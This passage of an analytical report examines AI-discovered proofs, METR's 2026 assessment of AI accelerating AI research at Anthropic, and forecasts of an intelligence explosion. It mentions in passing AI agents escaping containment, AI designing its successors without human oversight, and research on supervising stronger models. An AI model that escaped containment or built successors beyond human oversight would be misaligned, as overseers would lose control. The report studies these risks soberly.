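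| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |

All three systems would score about zero on an ordinary test. At 0.4 a month, the step from the first row to the second takes less than six months. The company reaches an even chance of solving the problem when about one attempt in 14,000 succeeds, which happens two years before a single attempt would have an even chance.

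The company also has to find the one good proof among thousands of bad ones. An expert who needed a day for each attempt would take 27 years to read 10,000 of them. Lean can do the sorting without an expert.

Checking helps even more inside a long proof. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time would get a whole 100-step proof right about once in 38,000 tries. If a computer checks each step as the AI writes it, the AI can keep the good steps and repeat only the bad ones, so it needs about 111 tries at single steps. Anthropic divided up the work in a similar way when Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Dozens of agents proved 30,300 smaller theorems and built on them. They finished the job in 11 days, although people had expected it to take years.

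### What the calculations leave unexplained

Both calculations assume that the odds keep improving, but neither explains why. Larger models, better training and AI help with the research would each produce the same flood of results. The calculations show only that such a flood can happen without any acceleration in ability.

The formula for many attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1 in 10,000, but 10,000 attempts at each problem will solve only 10% of them, instead of the 63% that the formula predicts. More ideas are not always enough either. In the first session of its August work on the zeta zeros, Claude produced 650 ideas, and all of them failed. The second session, which used about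 60 coordinated agents, succeeded.

Nobody outside the companies can work out the success rates. Henry Wilton, whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts, complains that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it chose its problems or how often it failed. The October papers would have come from about 750 attempted problems if OpenAI's models solved half of what they tried, but from about 15,000 if the models succeeded as rarely as AlphaProof Nexus did on Erdős problems.

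Large numbers of attempts do not explain the quality of the ideas either, because a search can pick out a good idea only if the model can produce it. Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, found that OpenAI's models had used a favourite trick of his in two problems that he thought could not be further apart.

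It is also hard to explain by luck that OpenAI and Anthropic both produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP. If each proof had depended on a rare success, the two would seldom have coincided. OpenAI may already have had its proof and published it when Anthropic published. Even so, both companies' models had become able to prove the theorem at roughly the same time, and Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs use similar techniques.

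### How mathematicians have responded

Tao's main concern is whether people can understand the results. He ranked three of the November proofs by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids, came first because people could read it. The new Navier–Stokes proof came second because it still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) looks for ways to use AI to deepen human understanding instead of replacing it.

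The October papers show how hard this may be. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found the AI's paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. It relied on a bizarre new construction, which she compared to the work of aliens, but she also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

In June, Tao predicted "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. OpenAI's August results reminded Willison (2026), a software developer, of this prediction. The Riemann proof only partly fits it, since Claude contributed one of the central ideas. The need for human understanding has not slowed AI down so far. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil the Riemann proof, but the VP ≠ VNP result came three days after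 it.

Others see proof search becoming an industry. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) condemns a "corporate model of proof production" that values technical validity over understanding and leaves no human responsible for the work. It also objects that no mathematician could be fully certain of the proof. The Lean certification largely resolves that objection, but not the complaint about understanding. Wilton regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over centuries, and compares the October release to a tsunami.

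The industrial view fits the 10,000 agents and the $15 million well. If it explained all the results, the supply of new theorems should grow about as fast as spending on computers, which would be a steep trend, not a singularity. But some of the results were cheap. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, which they had checked and simplified.

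Aaronson takes the results as a warning. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that they should worry if AI agents escaped from containment and AI solved great mathematical problems. In his view, people who accepted that test should not replace it with a harder one now that AI has passed it. This is fair, because hindsight can't influence a test that people set in advance. However, the test was about what AI can do, and AI could have passed it after a long, steady climb.

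Yudkowsky argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as AI picking off a famous problem that happened to suit it, because people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a sign of dangerously capable AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The material isn't yet fit for weapons, but the same process may soon produce some that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test, which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI.

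## How far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and carries out many of its experiments. Unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, much of this work might help train better models. If it does, Anthropic may have the feedback loop that a singularity requires, and measurements of that loop bear on the question more directly than any contest score or famous theorem.

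The loop is hard to measure, because AI can do much of the work without speeding up research much. If researchers had always spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, models would improve at nearly the old pace even with Claude writing all the code. The amount of code Claude writes, how much more productive it makes researchers, and the pace at which models improve are separate quantities, and the numbers for them differ widely.

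### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of Claude. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark explains that the company wanted to prepare people for what was coming. The table gives the main results from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
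| Share of new code that Claude wrote | a few per cent, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| New code per engineer per day | steady, 2021–2024 | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Success at the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small AI model | 3-fold, May 2025 | 52-fold, April 2026 |
| How often Claude's next research step beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

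The 52-fold speed-up is the most striking result, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program run four times as fast. Speeding up a program is also a clear example of a verifiable task, because Anthropic fixes the goal in advance and Claude can rewrite the program, time it and try again.

The last row comes closest to measuring research judgment, but it overstates Claude's because Anthropic tested only moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to each of these 129 moments and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's actual next step. Claude's score of 64% therefore doesn't mean that it has better judgment than people. Its improvement since November is more informative, and Anthropic itself says that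 Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals.

In another experiment, agents running on Claude worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

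### From code to research

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing, and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much more research an eightfold increase in code could represent. His simplest formula is

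U = M^β

- U is the uplift.
- M is the increase in code, which is 8.
- β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa takes it to be one half.

The uplift is then √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI gives no help at all with the other half of the job.

The formula also assumes a particular trade-off between code and other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. Kwa varied that assumption and found that the result hardly changed.

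| Can extra code make up for less of other work? | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| Partly (the simple formula) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| Almost entirely | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding. To have produced eight times as much code, they must then have become 23 times as productive per hour of coding, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If extra code can replace almost any other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The total is about the same in both cases.

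The quality of the code matters more. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, and to about 2 if AI's code is also wordier. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the factor could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

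Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would make AI as useful as letting every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which it considers very unlikely. In a wider survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

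People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic.

METR and Anthropic had already disagreed over surveys like these. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report, based partly on a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely, and asked for measurements that would give earlier warning.

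### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR was later able to examine such measurements itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

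METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The last column below shows how far ahead of its old trend Anthropic would be after a year at each pace.

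| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternatives | 1.1 | 1 month |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 5 months |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 11 months |
| Highest of the alternatives | 2.9 | 23 months |

Even the highest figure is far too small for a discontinuity. If the result is right, it is a slope change.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from other reasonable choices, particularly about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks lie further apart on the scale, models that have recently begun to solve them have made more progress. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.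 Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy for its best models.

The 1.9 figure also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster. This could help explain why the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case their scores are misleading.

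### Models the public had not seen

Anthropic often uses a model internally before releasing it, so its public releases lag behind its progress. METR could include unreleased models by dating each one to the day most employees could use it. It did not try these models itself and had to rely on Anthropic's records of their scores.

The extra points help distinguish a one-time jump in scores from a lasting change in how fast they rise. As Mowshowitz explains, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then resumed rising at the old rate. The unreleased models are too strong to fit that pattern well. Including the newest of them raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old one, which led METR to consider a lasting change more plausible.

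They also show a problem with watching for an intelligence explosion from outside. A model that speeds up research starts to do so when employees get it, not when customers do. If each generation takes less time to develop, the newest public model may fall further behind the one employees are using for research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that more computers, the simplest explanation for the faster pace, did not cause it. Anthropic was still using more computation to train each generation of models, but that growth had not sped up, so it could explain why the old pace continued but not why it doubled.

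Causes other than AI are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that such causes played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 most of the acceleration, which it guesses was about 80%, came from AI. METR's main estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

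The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's researchers disagree on the share. Another researcher described a plausible mechanism, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still wait days for computers, and many of the extra ideas may be poor.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to double the overall pace. She did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

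1. Models improve through more training computation and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units without faster growth in computation, better methods must supply three units instead of one. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must then get 4 to 9 times as much done.
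3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks it might have to be about 10.

Anthropic staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate. However, METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions, which makes the match less impressive. Kwa quotes a simpler rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55. By that rule, a 3.5-fold uplift in labour would double the pace of research. Kwa's own estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, based on code from the spring, would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

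In all the calculations, doubling the pace requires much more than doubling productivity. This counts slightly against METR's attribution, because for it to be right, AI would have to help researchers far more than the most cautious estimates suggest. But the estimates from code are several months older than METR's assessment, and Anthropic had better models by October.

### Looking for bottlenecks

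METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This matters because a shortage of computers for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

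People could still be a bottleneck in AI research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. AI can speed up research considerably by helping people do it, but the last few tasks that require a person would then limit how fast it goes.

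### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could say where Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and forecasts.

Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even with all the evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

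There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future by criticising the removals. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computers between safety and making models more capable.

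Outsiders can partly check the faster pace against Epoch AI's own index. Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after the assessment, scored 174, compared with 150 for GPT-5 fifteen months earlier. That is about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. The ratio happens to equal METR's figure for all developers. The calculation depends heavily on one record-setting model, but it makes some acceleration believable without Anthropic's private data.

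The 80% figure is different, because METR's reasons for it are among the parts Anthropic removed. Readers can treat it as the opinion of a careful group that saw much more than they did, but they have little basis for distinguishing 80% from 50%. The difference matters because only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI can feed back into itself.

### The dispute over the doubling threshold

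Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computation or other inputs.

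In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was well short of producing such a doubling. By August, its public risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

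In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese report on that filing, 杨 (2026) notes that Anthropic had not yet judged that any model exceeded the threshold. The company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became possible. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

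On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first was about one model and the second was about the progress Anthropic expected from future models.

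Part of the dispute comes from the wording. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which may be higher than METR's average for a period that included a slow stretch, so a pace of 1.9 times METR's baseline could be well under double Anthropic's. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so the company can meet the threshold before anyone measures a doubling. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

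### Is the speed-up itself growing?

METR's main analysis compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average after it. It can detect a change of slope, but not a further rise in the rate within the past year, which would be the sign of a singularity.

Limited evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing. Staff estimates of their own speed-up rose from 4x in March to 12x in October, but the March figure came from a survey about output and the October figure from emoji votes about speed. Estimates of AI's effect on the overall pace also rose, from Todd's 1.2x in the spring to 1.7x in November, though different people used different methods. In its account of the causes, METR also gives AI a larger role in October 2026 than in late 2025. However, the total pace could have stayed the same if other sources of progress faded as AI's contribution grew.

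AI must contribute more each year even to hold software progress at twice its old pace. Suppose that software doubles whenever total research effort to date doubles (an r of 1), and that both used to double every year. For software to double every six months, total effort must quadruple every year. If hiring and new computers still only double effort each year, AI's uplift must also double each year to maintain the new pace. Progress would accelerate further only if the uplift grew faster than that.

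Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. For the second, he argues that a doubled pace without a matching acceleration in computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. He adds that a shortage of computers could still slow research later. He raised his estimate of the third stage only a little. He considers it clear that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but says whether progress would then keep accelerating "still could go either way".

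For about a year, Anthropic's models have probably improved around twice as fast as before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Nobody has yet published a measurement of a further increase in that pace.

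## Forecasts of runaway AI research, and the case against them

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters concluded that AI would soon take over most of the work of AI research, and that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Their main new evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That finding describes the past year. Predicting a singularity from it requires further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those.

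### From proofs to research

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind within about three months. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His argument has four steps:

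1. AI went from struggling with high-school contests to solving famous open problems in about two years, because a computer can check proofs.
2. Much of AI research is verifiable too. A company can train a model with a new method and measure whether it learns faster or scores higher.
3. AI should therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
4. Automated research will fit so much progress into a single year that AI will soon match the best people in every other field.

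Patel quotes an objection from Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things and often value a theorem for the ideas it leads to, while AI companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone knows why. So working through thousands of dull ideas might be a good way to improve a training method, even though it is a poor way to do mathematics.

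Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many people already knew its main ingredient, a mechanism called attention. If the field overlooks combinations like this, a persistent AI that has read everything should find more of them.

The transformer also illustrates a problem with the argument. Chan and colleagues note that it gives large gains when training uses a lot of computation, but small gains when training uses little. An AI that tested ideas in small experiments might have rejected it. Unlike a proof that Lean accepts, which is correct whatever the size of the computer, a training method that does better than others at small scale may do worse at large scale.

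Experiments also take more computation than proof checks. If a reliable test of an idea needs a thousandth of the computation of a full training run, testing 10,000 ideas uses as much computation as ten full training runs.

Retesting can filter out most of the bad ideas that pass a noisy test. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works, and good ideas always pass the test, but 5% of bad ones pass by chance. Out of 10,000 ideas, 10 good ones and about 500 bad ones pass. Retesting those, and then retesting the ones that pass again, leaves the 10 good ideas and about one bad one, and takes only about 5% more tests. But retesting doesn't help if small experiments are wrong in the same direction every time.

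The evidence on AI's research judgment is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop. But they report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

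Patel himself used to doubt the second step. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that training on verifiable outcomes would be "doomed" if AI were close to learning the way people do. He introduced a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Terence Tao by arguing that science relies on judgment nobody understands well enough to build into a training loop. In another episode, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Patel now answers that the past fifteen years of AI progress didn't need much new theory. That seems right, and it makes his argument fairly convincing for the many parts of AI research that consist of improving a known kind of system. His argument is weaker for deciding which ideas deserve a full-scale test.

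An avalanche of this kind might also stop. Mathematics had a stock of old problems that people had failed to solve, and AI solved many of them at about the same time. There is also a stock of overlooked combinations of training methods. If AI used it up in a year, progress would leap ahead and then slow down, which is a level shift. Patel's analogy supports a burst of fast progress, but it doesn't show whether the pace would keep rising.

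### Why doubling progress takes so much labour

Cotra starts from METR's measurement rather than an analogy. She estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace initially required four to nine times the research labour and now requires perhaps ten times.

The four and nine are the squares of two and three, the range she allows for the speed-up in finding better methods. The squaring comes from a production function, which is an economist's formula for how inputs combine to produce output. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas function:

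F = Kᵞ · L¹⁻ᵞ

- F is effective research effort.
- K is the computation available for experiments.
- L is research labour, human and AI together.
- γ is the weight on computation, which she sets at ½.

If computation (K) stays fixed and γ is ½, research (F) rises with the square root of labour (L), so labour must grow fourfold to double research and ninefold to triple it. If computation mattered more, with a γ of ⅔, labour would have to grow 8-fold to double research and 27-fold to triple it.

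Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift means more than giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one. She compares the uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

She forecasts superintelligence within a year because she assumes that this acceleration compounds. Better models speed up the researchers, who then produce the next models sooner. In a simple version of the calculation, a "unit" is the progress Anthropic used to make in a year, and each unit doubles the pace again. At twice the old pace, the next unit takes six months. The one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and an endless series of units takes 12 months in total.

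The result depends heavily on how much progress each doubling of the pace requires. If each one requires two units, the whole series lasts 24 months instead of 12. If each requires twice as much progress as the last (one unit, then two, then four), every doubling takes six months, and the pace grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. METR's main result compares one average rate with another, so it doesn't show which case applies. Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive, and its dramatic outcome depends on the disputed assumption that every doubling requires the same amount of progress.

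### Can labour replace computers?

The most common objection to such forecasts is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cobb-Douglas allows for this only partly, because it implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computation. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cobb-Douglas is the case in which σ is 1, and the general formula is

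F = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

The table keeps computation fixed and shows how much labour it takes to speed up research.

| σ | Labour needed to double research | Labour needed to triple it | Most that labour alone can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 times | 9 times | No limit |
| 0.7 | 5.4 times | 26 times | 5 times the old pace |
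| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | Just under twice the old pace |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No gain |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily substitute computation for researchers should respond by buying far more computation per researcher, and these companies did. Computation per researcher rose by about 2.6% for every 1% fall in its relative price, which gives the σ of 2.58 in the table.

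The economists then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computation with the number of experiments near the size of the best models that a company could run. The best models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even as computation became cheaper. This time they estimated σ at about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

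The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions. They are also crude, because the calculation assumes that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

METR's result is probably better evidence. If Davidson is right that it refutes the strictest views about bottlenecks, it rules out a σ of zero in the table, and probably 0.5 as well. It does not rule out 0.7, at which research could easily double or triple in speed and then stall at about five times its old pace. Davidson thinks bottlenecks that take effect late, as these do, were always the most plausible. He adds that some methods may work only in very large training runs, so discovering them would require ever more computation,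 however clever the researchers were.

Even huge numbers of AI researchers would not overcome such a ceiling. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. Once AI matches human experts, that would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. With a σ of 0.7, that workforce would make research only about five times as fast unless OpenAI also got more computers for experiments. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would add dramatically to what AI can do.

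### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, combined several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Everyone on the team now thinks this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

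They were surprised by how much AI had already sped up progress. The 1.7-fold acceleration they attribute to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

The size of that surprise depends on METR's central estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the total pace had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI caused half of that increase, it would have contributed a factor of 1.15. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so the low end of METR's range would not have surprised him.

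The team's methods differ in whether they include the feedback that could cause a singularity.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | Does it include feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 | No |
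| Extend the growing uplift from each extra point on the ECI | July or December 2027 | Not directly |
| Davidson's simple model | 2027 | Yes, it assumes an explosion |
| The team's own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

Most of these dates don't depend on a singularity. The methods without feedback extend recent trends and still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A steep trend could therefore produce a superhuman AI researcher almost as soon as an intelligence explosion would, and the two differ mainly in what happens after that.

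Extrapolating from such a short record is risky. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-curve passes 90% around January 2027. Both projections assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend implies, but people may still be doing those tasks because AI is bad at them. Todd also expects nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but his forecast adds little evidence because he extrapolates the same Anthropic data.

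The team's own model has a different weakness. It simulates many possible futures, and the researchers kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November. Fewer than 400 of Kokotajlo's 10,000 simulations would have reached that level. A model that gives such a low probability to what happened may be wrong, and if it is, the few remaining simulations are a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model went wrong and discuss possible reasons, but could not reach strong conclusions. They also tried keeping only the simulations in which AI's contribution had been 1.2-fold in May, which moved the forecast later.

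### Would progress keep accelerating?

Full automation would not by itself cause an explosion, and Davidson considers METR's result only moderate evidence that one would follow. His simple model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only singularity happens, so it can't be used as evidence that one will.

Whether AI research runs away depends mostly on whether r, the returns to research, stays above 1. The value of r already takes into account the common objection that ideas get harder to find, because harder ideas mean fewer doublings of software for the same effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses r to model what happens after AI takes over the research, and estimates that r is between 1 and 4.

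*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists several earlier and later estimates. The last two columns of the table below show what each would imply if AI did all the research, computation never ran short and the first doubling of software took 4.5 months.

| Basis of the estimate | r | Range | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Doublings of software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
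| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never | – |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7.6 years | 51 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 years | 20 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.5 years | 16 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.2 years | 7 |

An r slightly above 1 produces an explosion, but a very slow one. With an r of 1.07, software would have to become about two million billion times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast. Efficiency would probably reach a physical limit long before that. A dramatic explosion requires an r well above 1, and only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1.

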